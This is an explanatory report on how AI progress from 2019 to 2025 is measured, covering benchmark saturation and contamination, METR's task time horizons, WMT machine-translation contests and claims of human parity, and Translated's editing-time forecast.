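# How fast AI improved from 2019 to 2025, from machine translation to agents: what the benchmarks measure and whether they form one curve

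## What a benchmark trend is, and what was being measured in 2019

Researchers usually measure progress in artificial intelligence with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare different systems. Between 2019 and 2025, the best-known measures shifted from the quality of translated sentences to how long people would keep talking to a chatbot, and then to whether a program could finish hours of research or programming on its own. Whether these should be drawn as one rising line depends on what each measure counts and on a few terms that are easily confused.

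SWE-bench Verified is a typical modern benchmark. Each task is a reported problem from a popular open-source Python project, and a system's fix counts only if the failing software tests now pass and no others break. A scoring rule can sometimes give the wrong result. In a flight-booking test described in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing even though it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better deal than the test designers had planned for.

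A human baseline is the result that people get on the same tasks as a model. A model's score of 60% on a set of chemistry questions is easier to interpret if we know that specialists score 70%. What counts as "human-level" therefore depends on which people took the test and under what conditions. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, Rein said that timing random people would tell you little, because they don't do such tasks in real life. He works at METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires a developer to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how it recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's.

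A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, so it loses that status as better models are released. OpenAI's GPT-2 was a frontier model in 2019, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one in early 2025. A trend line through frontier models connects different systems, often from different companies.

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent asked to book a flight looks up the options, chooses one and submits the booking. A careful grader then checks the airline's database for the reservation instead of relying on the agent's final message. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during the test. In the METR tests reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), for instance, the standard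 harness let a model run Python and Bash commands and trimmed the record of earlier steps when it grew too long for the model to process.

A benchmark score reflects both the model and its harness. Kwa and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1, a slightly different harness from the rest because both seemed to struggle with tools in the standard one. This was reasonable, but it meant that conditions were not quite identical even within one study. As Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes, people in the field use "harness" and "scaffold" loosely, and many papers use "scaffold" for what this report calls a harness.

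### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, is the standard example. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several frontier models have passed 90 on it, and that the developers of newer ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score. A missing score doesn't prove saturation, though, because developers also leave tests out when they cost too much to run or the result would be unflattering.

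The ceiling is often below 100 because some questions have wrong answers in the key and some tasks have a requirement that nobody wrote down. Rein uses "noise ceiling" to mean the highest score a system can reasonably reach on such a test.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation in a way that can be calculated. A benchmark is saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated, since a new kind of model may still score clearly higher. The definition does not involve human performance, and two models can both beat the human baseline and still be easy to tell apart.

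The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its uncertainty and near 0 when it is large. By this measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones.

I would not lean hard on the 29.

The uncertainty depends on the number of questions, and Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number so that a few enormous benchmarks don't outweigh the rest. On a hypothetical test of 400 questions where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, this method counts 20 questions and gives a saturation index of about 0.84, which is high, while counting all 400 gives about 0.03, which is low. When they checked the effect of using the full question count, the ranking of benchmarks stayed largely intact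 (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The share of benchmarks that count as saturated therefore depends partly on which count is used.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One problem contains the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model is given only "Jerica is" and completes the sentence exactly, it was very likely trained on the problem.

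*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a much blunter case. Researchers gave four publicly available base models (models that have not yet had their final tuning) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, and in one case reproduced a typo from the original. It leaked 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four. A DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points. The correction is harsh, because it assumes the model could have solved none of the leaked questions without having seen them, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to that assumption alone.

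Agents can also find the answers on the live web during the test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) lists this as search-time contamination, and it can inflate scores even on a benchmark that was clean when its designers built it.

Contamination can distort a trend because the longer a test has been public, the more likely its questions are to have entered a model's training data. This will tend to raise later scores more than early ones and make progress look too steep. The obvious defence is to keep the questions private. Akhtar and colleagues found little sign that this delays saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support a firm conclusion.

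### Straight lines, exponentials and S-curves

A linear trend adds the same amount in each period: 10, 20, 30, 40. An exponential trend multiplies by the same factor: 10, 20, 40, 80. An S-shaped trend starts slowly, climbs steeply and levels off below a ceiling. Early on, an S-shaped trend looks nearly the same as an exponential one, so people often argue about which they are seeing.

A percentage score has to flatten near 100, however fast the system is improving. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and its successors halve the number of errors every year. The scores run 60, 80, 90, 95, 97.5. The yearly gain shrinks from 20 points to 2.5, even though errors fall at the same rate throughout. Scores also rise slowly at first if most of the questions are about equally hard, because a system well below that level fails nearly all of them, and improvement barely shows in the score until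 the system gets close.

A duration has no built-in maximum. If the measure is the length of task a system can complete, a result of one hour can become two hours, or two hundred. This is why METR uses human working time as its scale. It is a measure of how hard the task is, and the AI system itself usually finishes much faster. (Some durations are better when they fall, like the seconds a translator spends fixing a machine's sentence. Those do have a limit, since the translator still has to read the thing.)

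A benchmark can run out of hard enough tasks even when its scale has no upper limit. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of its tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

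METR fits an exponential to its results because a straight line matched the data from 2019 to early 2025 much worse, and because fitting an S-curve requires some evidence of slowing, which METR has not seen. Without that evidence, tiny changes in the data move the estimated ceiling enormously. But the first half of an S-curve would also fit an exponential well, so the good fit so far is limited evidence about the future.

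The usual summary of an exponential trend is its doubling time, the time in which the quantity becomes twice as large:

doubling time = elapsed time ÷ log2(later value ÷ earlier value)

The logarithm to base 2 counts the doublings. Suppose a system can handle 5-minute tasks at first and 40-minute tasks 24 months later. The ratio is 8, which is three doublings, so the doubling time is 24 ÷ 3 = 8 months. If the true later value was 20 minutes, there were only two doublings, and the doubling time is 12 months. An error in one measurement can change a two-point estimate this much, which is why Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through the logarithms of all their measurements instead. If a quantity is falling, the formula gives a negative number whose absolute value is the halving time.

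The formula gives an answer for any two positive numbers, including percentages. But a score that has doubled from 45% to 90% cannot double again, because the maximum is 100%.

### From separate machines to one general model

In 2019 the systems behind these measures were largely unrelated. Translation engines such as Google Translate and DeepL were neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, trained on huge numbers of sentences paired with human translations. They only translated, which makes them narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses that term for a system built for one task or a few very similar ones.

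Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri used software to turn speech into text and a classifier to match the text to one of a list of known requests, such as setting a timer or playing a song. The assistant then carried out the request or gave a largely scripted reply. Open-ended conversation was a research problem, and university teams competed to build chatbots that people would willingly talk to for more than a few minutes.

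GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, continued text. Given a passage, it assigned a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and repeating that step produced paragraphs. It had no tools and couldn't act on anything. Researchers can still test such a model on a multiple-choice question, such as which of four files probably contains a password, by checking which option it rates as most likely. METR used short questions of this kind to include GPT-2 at the start of its time-horizon series.

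Text continuation turned out to be the general method. A model trained on enough text in many languages can translate by continuing a prompt that asks for a translation, and it can hold a conversation or write a program the same way. The transformer, the design underlying these models, came out of work on translation in 2017. Developers then trained much larger versions on far more text and tuned them to follow instructions. ChatGPT brought these models to the public at the end of 2022. Later models also wrote out intermediate steps before answering, and they became agents when run inside a harness, which is software that lets a model use tools and act on the results. By 2025 a single frontier model could translate text, hold an hour-long conversation, search the web to write a report and repair software.

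The tests changed as the systems did. Anthropic describes a move from single questions with single answers to tests in which an agent takes many steps and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. Designers also tend to build new benchmarks around what current models can't do. Kwa and colleagues point to HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers filtered the questions against the best language models of the day. This practice partly explains both the low scores on a new test of this kind and the steep climb that follows.

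Any line from 2019 to 2025 therefore has a gap. The early translation engines have no score on software tasks because nobody could have tested them on such tasks. Even within METR's single series, the measurement has changed. In January 2026, METR added, altered and removed tasks, replaced the software that runs them, and re-estimated 14 models, with somewhat different results. The last column of the table below deserves the most attention.

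| Measure | Unit | Compared with | Years covered | Did the test stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation contests | Human ratings of translated text | Professional translations | Late 2010s onward | No: new texts each year, and changing rating methods |
| Time to edit | Seconds per word | Translators correcting human work | Mid-2010s onward | The unit did; the texts and translators varied |
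| Chatbot conversations | Minutes per conversation, and user ratings | A target length and rating | 2017 onward | Partly: similar rules, different users and topics |
| 50% and 80% time horizon | Skilled-human working time | Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity | 2019–2026 | No: METR revised the tasks and the test software |
| Deep research tests | Share of questions answered, or graded reports | People attempting similar work, where a baseline exists | 2025–2026 | Partly: fixed questions, but a changing web |
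| Agent reliability (pass^k) | Share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed | Usually other models | 2024–2026 | No: designers issued revised versions |
| Capability index | Points on a statistical scale | Other models | 2023–2026 | No: the mix of benchmarks changes |

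## Translation quality and the claim of human parity

Translation has the longest benchmark record in this report. Researchers have held a yearly contest since 2006, first at a workshop and now at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which systems translate the same new texts and people judge the results. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its Chinese–English system had reached human parity, and researchers have argued about the phrase ever since. Much of the argument is about how to score a translation.

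### How people and programs score a translation

Take a German warning on a medicine box: "Nehmen Sie dieses Arzneimittel nicht mit Alkohol ein." A translator has written "Do not take this medicine with alcohol." This is the reference, the human translation that serves as the standard. Two imaginary systems produce these:

- System A: "Do take this medicine with alcohol."
- System B: "Avoid alcohol while taking this medicine."

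System A has dropped one word and could hurt someone. System B is fine.

BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference. It takes the share of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference, and combines them:

BLEU = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Here p1 to p4 are the four shares, c is the length of the translation and r the length of the reference. The first factor penalises translations that are shorter than the reference. Leaving punctuation aside, System A matches 6 of 6 words, 4 of 5 pairs, 3 of 4 triples and 2 of 3 runs of four. The length penalty is 0.85 and the second factor is 0.80, so the score is 0.67, which people usually write as 67. System B shares three words and one pair with the reference but no triple, so it scores 0. IBM's researchers designed BLEU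 for whole test sets, where accidents like this partly cancel out. They matter more when all the systems are good and differ mainly in wording.

COMET, a learned metric from 2020, is a neural network trained on human ratings. It uses the source text, the translation and the reference to predict the score a person would give. It can give System B a high score for having the right meaning in different words, and it would probably rank B above A here.

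Learned metrics also have flaws. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, corrupted human reference translations to check whether scores fell as they should. In one test they swapped names, so that a painting by Vicente Siso became one by Pablo Picasso. The two strongest learned metrics gave a translation a higher score against the corrupted reference than against the clean one in about a quarter of cases. With chrF, a relative of BLEU that counts matching strings of letters, this happened in 98% of cases.

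*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the three main methods human judges use to evaluate translations. In direct assessment, a rater gives each translation a single number. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark every faulty stretch of text and record its severity and type; a minor error usually deducts 1 point and a major one 5. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a cheaper compromise in which annotators mark major and minor errors without classifying them by type, then score the translation from 0 to 100.

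An MQM annotator would mark one major error in System A's translation and no errors in System B's, though B might lose one point for being slightly broader than the German. The scoring guide in *Contrastive ESA* would place A between 0 and 20, the band for translations that violate the meaning, and B above 85. Direct assessment scores are harder to predict. A hurried rater might give A an 80 because it reads well and nearly every word is right, and nobody could tell from the score that the rater had missed the error in meaning.

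Professionals also disagree a good deal. When Zouhar and colleagues had two professional translators score the same English–Japanese translation, their scores differed by 20 points on average. When the same translator scored a translation twice, the two scores differed by about 10 points.

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) give an example from the 2026 contest in which automatic scores conflicted with a human judge's ratings of four Czech translations of a remark about a racehorse. The translation the judge rated lowest, at 70, got the highest automatic score, 86.0, while the one the judge rated 100 got 83.2.

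### Human parity, 2018 to 2021

Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) defines human parity on a test set as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give a system's translations and the scores they give human translations of the same texts. The paper's finding of parity therefore holds for one test set, one language direction and one group of raters.

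Under this definition, small studies and careless raters make parity easier to find, because both increase the margin of error. Suppose human translations average 80 and a machine's average 76, with a margin of error of 5 points on the difference. The machine has then reached parity. With four times as many ratings, the margin would shrink to about 2.5 points, and the same translations would no longer meet the definition.

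Microsoft tested its system on a public set of news sentences from WMT's 2017 contest. Bilingual crowd workers rated the translations one sentence at a time by direct assessment. The system's scores were not significantly different from those of professional translations Microsoft had commissioned. Two groups re-examined the claim of human parity within months.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's output and a human translation. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, the translators chose the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they saw whole articles, they chose the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%. A translated article can use two different names for the same company, or change "she" to "he" halfway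 through, even though each sentence looks correct on its own.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that half of the Chinese sentences in the test set were English sentences translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the wording of the original language, so the system was partly turning English back into English. They found no significant difference between human and machine translations of those sentences, but the human translations were better when the source was first written in Chinese. Professional translators also saw a wider gap than non-experts did.

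WMT's organisers addressed part of this criticism. For the 2019 contest, WMT19, they used only texts written in the source language and showed many raters the sentences in their original order. In their findings paper, they still credited Facebook's English–German system with "super-human" performance and reported ties with human translators for English–Russian and German–English. Toral (2020) repeated the evaluation for these three directions with professional translators and more context. He concluded that the results supported parity for English–German, but not "super-human" performance there or parity in the other two directions.

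The largest re-rating came a year later and used the systems of WMT20. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors by MQM with the whole document visible. For English–German, the two ordinary human translations received 0.75 and 0.91 penalty points per segment, while the best machine translation received 2.02. WMT's own cheaper ratings had mostly missed this gap and had mixed human and machine translations together in the ranking.

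### The winning clusters of 2024 and 2025

By 2024 general-purpose language models dominated the WMT translation contest. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 9 of 11 language pairs, and that the human reference was in the winning cluster for 7. A year later, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won in 14 pairs, and that the human reference was in the winning cluster for only 6 of 15.

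WMT groups neighbouring systems in the ranking into clusters. It draws a line between two clusters wherever every system above the line scored significantly better than every system below it, and the top group is the winning cluster. Systems in the same cluster can still differ significantly. If the differences between A and B and between B and C are not significant, all three share a cluster, even if A is significantly better than C.

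A human reference in the winning cluster may therefore have tied with the best machines or beaten all of them. A reference outside the cluster did significantly worse than at least one machine, which happened in 4 of 11 language pairs in 2024 and in 9 of 15 in 2025.

The number of clusters also depends on how sensitive the ratings are. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared rating methods on a sample of translations from eight WMT24 entries, including the human reference. The official ESA ratings for this sample put seven of the eight entries in one cluster and the remaining entry in another. A more detailed method divided the same translations into seven clusters. The full set of official ratings produced one more cluster than the sample did, which separated only the human reference from the rest. Under Microsoft's definition, the smaller sample would therefore have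 supported a parity claim that the full set did not.

The number of clusters also depends on how the same text is presented to annotators. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), human ratings of separate segments produced four clusters, and ratings of whole documents produced six. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human reference still shared the top cluster.

The two contests were different tests, so the fall in the human share from 7 of 11 (64%) to 6 of 15 (40%) does not by itself show a year of progress.

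Only eight language pairs appear in both 2024 and 2025. English–Spanish, where the best systems of 2024 were close to flawless, had no human evaluation in 2025. The 2025 evaluation added translation from English into Bhojpuri, Maasai, Estonian and Egyptian Arabic.

The organisers also chose harder texts. In 2025 they introduced difficulty sampling, which uses a model that predicts, from the source text alone, how well systems will translate it. They scored each paragraph of a candidate document, averaged the scores and kept the documents predicted to be hardest. They did this only for news, social media and speech, because they had too little material in the other categories to be selective. For speech, this removed 90% of the clips. For English news they used only opinion pieces, which tend to have a more literary style than straight reporting.

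The text segments also got longer. WMT24's English social-media texts had 9,829 tokens (words and punctuation marks) in 531 segments, or about 18 per segment. In WMT25 the average segment had 98 words.

Harder and longer texts cause trouble for machines but also tire human translators, so it isn't obvious which side they favour. In a podcast summarised by the trade publication Slator, Tom Kocmi, who leads the contest, pointed out that the translators worked under time pressure and weren't allowed to start from a machine draft. He called claims of human parity unreliable. The fall from 64% to 40% could come from better machines, harder working conditions for the translators, or the change of languages, and the two counts alone cannot separate these causes.

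### When a system optimises the metric

Human evaluation is slow, so WMT used to publish an automatic ranking first. In the automatic ranking for WMT25, Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first for every language pair except one. That ranking overstated its quality. Human judges then placed it considerably below the best systems, though it was still the strongest entry among the smaller, open models that competed in a restricted category.

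A system can get such a result by generating a hundred candidate translations of a sentence, scoring them all with a metric and returning the one with the highest score. Each score reflects both the translation's quality and the metric's error, so choosing the highest favours good translations but also translations that the metric scores too highly. As the number of candidates grows, a larger share of the gain in score comes from the metric's errors. Using the metric as a reward during training has a similar effect.

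*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use automatic scores to choose among them. For example, in the 2024 contest, Unbabel's Tower-70B ranked first on automatic scores in every language pair, but human judges ranked it first in only 8 of 11. Kocmi and colleagues (2024) explained that Unbabel had probably used COMET to choose among candidate translations, and that the organisers had also used COMET for the automatic ranking.

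COMET has also become less reliable. Alon Lavie, one of the organisers of WMT's evaluation task, said on the same podcast that it underperformed in 2025 because its training data came from an earlier generation of systems. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's translation team, reproduces the official WMT26 comparison of metrics with human judgments. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with humans about which of two systems is better, the standard 2022 version of COMET scored 0.862, lower than the 0.890 scored by chrF, which only matches sequences of letters. Large language models that graded translations scored highest, at around 0.92.

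Developers now train their translation systems to score well with automatic graders, so these scores may be unreliable too. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Cohere rewarded its translation model with scores from a language model acting as judge. Some scores rose, but quality fell in a few languages with little training text because the judge was weak in them. Cohere added another round of training to correct this. WMT has stopped publishing preliminary automatic results.

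### Are human references still the best translations?

Beating a human translation means little if that translation is poor. Agencies write WMT's reference translations, and their quality varies. In 2024 the organisers ran an automatic check on the references before the contest and told two agencies that their work looked weak. The agency translating into Russian improved its text, but the one translating into Hindi replied that its translations were flawless. Human judges later placed the Hindi translations in the third cluster of the ranking.

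In *REBEAL*, Kim and colleagues examine how common such cases have become, using WMT's expert MQM ratings from 2022 to 2024. Annotators had marked errors in the human references the same way they did in the machine translations. Between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one error, depending on the language pair. A human reference ranked first in five of six pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024.

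English–German is the best pair to follow over time. Adding the 2020 ratings by Freitag and colleagues gives four contests in which experts marked errors by some version of MQM:

| Contest | Rank of the human translations | Translations compared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1st, 2nd and 3rd | 10 |
| 2022 | 1st and 3rd | 16 |
| 2023 | 1st | 13 |
| 2024 | 6th and 9th | 19 |

This is better evidence of a real change than the cluster counts. The language pair and general method stayed the same, and the raters were the kind critics had asked for in 2018. The annotators, guidelines and types of text varied, so Kim and colleagues compare ranks instead of scores. A different agency can also produce a worse reference translation. The Chinese–English reference already ranked 12th of 16 in 2023, so one low rank is weak evidence.

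The 2024 result also depends on the rating method. In the official ESA evaluation that year, the winning cluster included both German references and the Spanish one, which ranked 8th of 15 under MQM. The two sets of results are compatible, since a wide cluster can include a translation ranked sixth. But together they rule out any simple claim that machines had overtaken people at English–German by 2024. The safest reading is that the best systems were at least as good as the agency translations WMT bought.

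An agency translation is also a modest standard, because a professional produces it on an ordinary commission with a deadline. A careful literary translator with a month to work would presumably do better, but WMT doesn't make that comparison.

### WMT26 and contrastive evaluation

Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the conference programme, lists the 2026 findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". "Contrastive" and "dynamic" refer to changes that WMT (2026) announced in its call for entries. In contrastive evaluation, an annotator sees several translations of the same document at once. Dynamic sampling distributes the ratings across systems so that people can judge every submission, whereas earlier contests used automatic scores to drop the weak ones.

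Zouhar and colleagues tried the contrastive method on English–Japanese texts from WMT25. Annotators needed 54 seconds per segment when they saw three translations side by side, compared with 78 when they saw one at a time, and the average disagreement between two annotators fell from 20 points to 17. The human translation averaged 75.5 when translations were shown one at a time and came fifth of ten, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and two others. With three side by side, it averaged 81.3 and came third. The test covered only 97 segments, so part of the shift may be chance, but it is still a useful warning that a human translation's rank can depend on how translations are shown to annotators.

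*In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors in the published ratings of 48 systems, split almost evenly between major and minor.

The official WMT26 references can't be used to extend the parity count of earlier years. Many language pairs have no human reference. For the companion task on automatic scoring, WMT (2026) described the existing references as machine output corrected by people or as pseudo-references, which are machine translations chosen with the help of software. Comparing a system with corrected machine output can show whether the correction helped, but not how the system compares with a person working alone.

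*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) compares translations that humans wrote from scratch for WMT26 with human corrections of machine drafts. The scores come from an automatic metric, so they need caution. The corrections had the best average rank of any entry, 1.3, and came first or second in every language pair that included them. The translations from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the table.

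If these scores reflect quality, a professional working alone now translates worse than a dozen machines, but better than any of them when starting from a machine draft. The metric may instead just favour polished text, or text that resembles machine output. *FACET* leaves that question to the human ratings. If the human ratings show the same pattern, it is more useful to know how much work correcting a machine draft takes, which researchers measure as editing time.

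### Harder tests

Zouhar and colleagues, several of whom help run WMT, consider ordinary test texts part of the problem. Their Last Translation Benchmark, released in September 2026, collects 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that current systems get wrong. Contributors submit a difficult text, image, recording or video with a correct translation. An example enters the set only if at least eight of ten automatic translations fail.

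One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse is feminine and also means "sister". Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used that word, although the record shows that both nurses are men. The human translator chose a masculine word for a health worker.

Each example comes with one or more rules written for it, and here the rule forbids the feminine noun. A language model then checks the translation against the rule. This is easier than grading a translation in general, because a model can check for a specified mistake even if it would have made that mistake itself. The final score is the percentage of examples on which a system breaks no rule, which is easier to interpret than a metric score of 86.

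This benchmark consists of examples chosen because machines fail on them and the supplied human translation passes, so a low score would not show that people translate better than machines. Its designers say that it does not estimate the quality a typical user gets. It does show that systems that look equal to professionals on average still make mistakes that a careful bilingual would catch. In a contract or on a medicine label, one such mistake may matter more than average quality.

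The best systems showed similar weaknesses on the special test suites at WMT25, where they still had trouble with non-standard writing, complex sentences, technical terms and grammatical gender.

### Speech and smaller languages

Speech was the hardest category in both 2024 and 2025, probably because most systems worked from an automatic transcript, and errors in the transcript carry over into the translation. Human translators did not always work from the same transcript as the systems. For the Czech speech in WMT25, they first corrected it against the video.

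Literary texts were also the easiest category at WMT25, but the organisers had not applied difficulty sampling to them, and the English literary material was two chapters of a single amateur story. In 2024, when the organisers did not use difficulty sampling for any category, literary texts were about as hard as news and social media.

For languages with little training text, recent progress looks very fast, though most of the evidence is automatic scores reported by developers. *Hy-MT3* compares two generations of Tencent's model on 64 lower-resource languages. For translation to and from English, the score rose from 67.8 to 92.7 out of 100. The test, FLORES-200, has been public since 2022, so test text in the training data may have contributed to the gain. The newer model scored 85.6 on WMT26, which used new texts, but that average leaves out three of the contest's smallest languages, Ligurian,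 Ladin and Northern Sámi.

The language models that do the grading are another source of doubt. Tencent's main score averages the grades from two of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also received the highest overall score, so it was grading its own work. Under a second scoring method with a different judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked below Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol.

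The judges' scores differ most on translation between Mandarin and languages such as Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian, where checking matters most. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 92.1 on this task by Tencent's main method and 71.8 by the other. Far fewer people can settle such a disagreement for Tibetan than for German or Spanish, so a developer who relies on automatic judges may not find out that the translations are bad.

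## Editing time as a measure of translation progress

Another way to judge a machine translation is to time a professional correcting it. A good draft needs only a quick read and a minor change, while a bad one can take longer to fix than translating from scratch. Unlike the ratings behind claims of human parity, editing time measures how much work a translation leaves. Translated, a company in Rome, calls this measure "time to edit". In 2022 it used the measure to forecast when correcting a machine's translation would take no longer than correcting a colleague's, and that date is now close.

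Translated sells human translation, machine translation and the software that connects them. The company supplied the data behind the forecast, chose which data to count and did the analysis itself.

### How Translated calculates it

time to edit = seconds spent checking and correcting a segment ÷ words in the segment

Time to edit is the number of seconds a translator spends on a segment, usually a sentence, divided by the number of words in its source text. A translator who spends 40 seconds on a 20-word sentence has a time to edit of 2 seconds per word.

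The fullest description is Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*. The company had collected over 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers working in Matecat, its editing software. It kept only edits from complete, high-quality jobs in English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and only sentences that matched nothing in the stores of past translations that translators reuse. It dropped sentences that nobody had edited, and sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, since the translator had probably been interrupted or the text was unusually hard. It also dropped jobs for large customers, whose customised systems do much better than average. The description does not state how many edits were left.

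TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) reported that average editing time fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds when the company announced its result. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gives a figure of around 3 seconds for 2017. A translation that needs no changes still takes about 1 second per word to read.

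### Three ways to extend the trend

A straight line is the simplest of the many curves that pass through 3.5 seconds in 2015 and 2 seconds in 2022. It falls by 1.5 seconds in seven years, or about 0.214 seconds a year. At that rate, the drop from 2 seconds to 1 takes another 4.7 years, so the line reaches 1 second around 2027.

Editing time might instead fall by a constant percentage. The drop from 3.5 seconds to 2 over seven years is a decline of 7.7% a year. At that rate, going from 2 seconds to 1 would take another 8.7 years, until around 2031.

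The third possibility is that only the time above 1 second shrinks, since no improvement in the machine can remove the reading. That excess was 2.5 seconds in 2015 and 1 second in 2022, a decline of 12.3% a year:

time to edit = 1 + 2.5 × 0.4^(t/7), where t is the number of years since 2015

The excess keeps getting smaller but never disappears, so this curve never reaches 1 second.

| Year | Straight line | Constant percentage | Levelling off at 1 second |
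|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2017 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2031 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

MultiLingual's figure of "around three seconds" for 2017 fits all three columns. Translated's chart had more points than this, and the company called the trend "surprisingly linear". But the three curves are never more than 0.17 seconds apart between 2015 and 2022, so only very precise yearly averages of comparable work could distinguish them. The company gives no margin of error in its description.

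Small changes in the starting values also shift the projected date. If the average in 2022 was 2.2 seconds instead of 2.0, the straight line reaches 1 second in mid-2028, which is closer to the "about six years" in Translated's 2022 press release, *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI*.

The straight line would reach zero in 2031, but translators will always need some time to check text, so the decline has to slow before then. It is unclear whether it will slow before or after editing time reaches 1 second.

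Translated hypothesizes that the trend looked straight because each equal step in quality requires exponentially more computing power, data and algorithmic progress, and the industry has been supplying exponentially more of all three. This could produce a straight line, but only while the two growth rates happen to match.

The company also expected sudden drops in editing time when translators moved from Google's older statistical system to its neural one, and later to Translated's own engine, ModernMT. Instead, editing time declined smoothly through both changes. Translated attributes this to translators switching at different times, which is plausible. The smooth decline could also have a more gradual cause, such as translators getting used to correcting machine translations.

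### What Translated has published since 2022

The average editing time should now be about 1.1 seconds if it has followed the straight line, and about 1.5 or 1.6 if it has followed either of the other two curves. A new figure would help a lot in choosing between them, but Translated does not appear to have published one.

Translated's *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* still claims a linear decline in editing time lasting more than a decade but gives no number. Translated's *Reducing Post-Editing Time While Getting More from Machine Translation* calls time to edit the primary standard for translation quality and also gives no number.

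The company's newer results use other measures. Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* charts progress towards "language singularity" in errors per thousand words, comparing Lara, Translated's current translation model, with the company's median translators and its top 1%. Translated's *The Power of Languages* puts Lara's error rate at 2.4 per thousand words.

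In its account of the 2022 forecast, Translated put raw machine translation at about 50 errors per thousand words, and the same text at about 5 after two professionals had reviewed it. If those counts were comparable with Lara's, its first drafts would have half as many errors as the reviewed text, and editing time should have fallen almost to the time needed to read the text.

They probably aren't comparable. The company's error comparison for Lara used chats, customer reviews and product descriptions. In a separate test on sentences from tourism, finance and technology, three professionals judged each translation. Only 65% of Lara's translations won approval for professional use from at least two of the three, compared with between 54% and 58% for the other systems.

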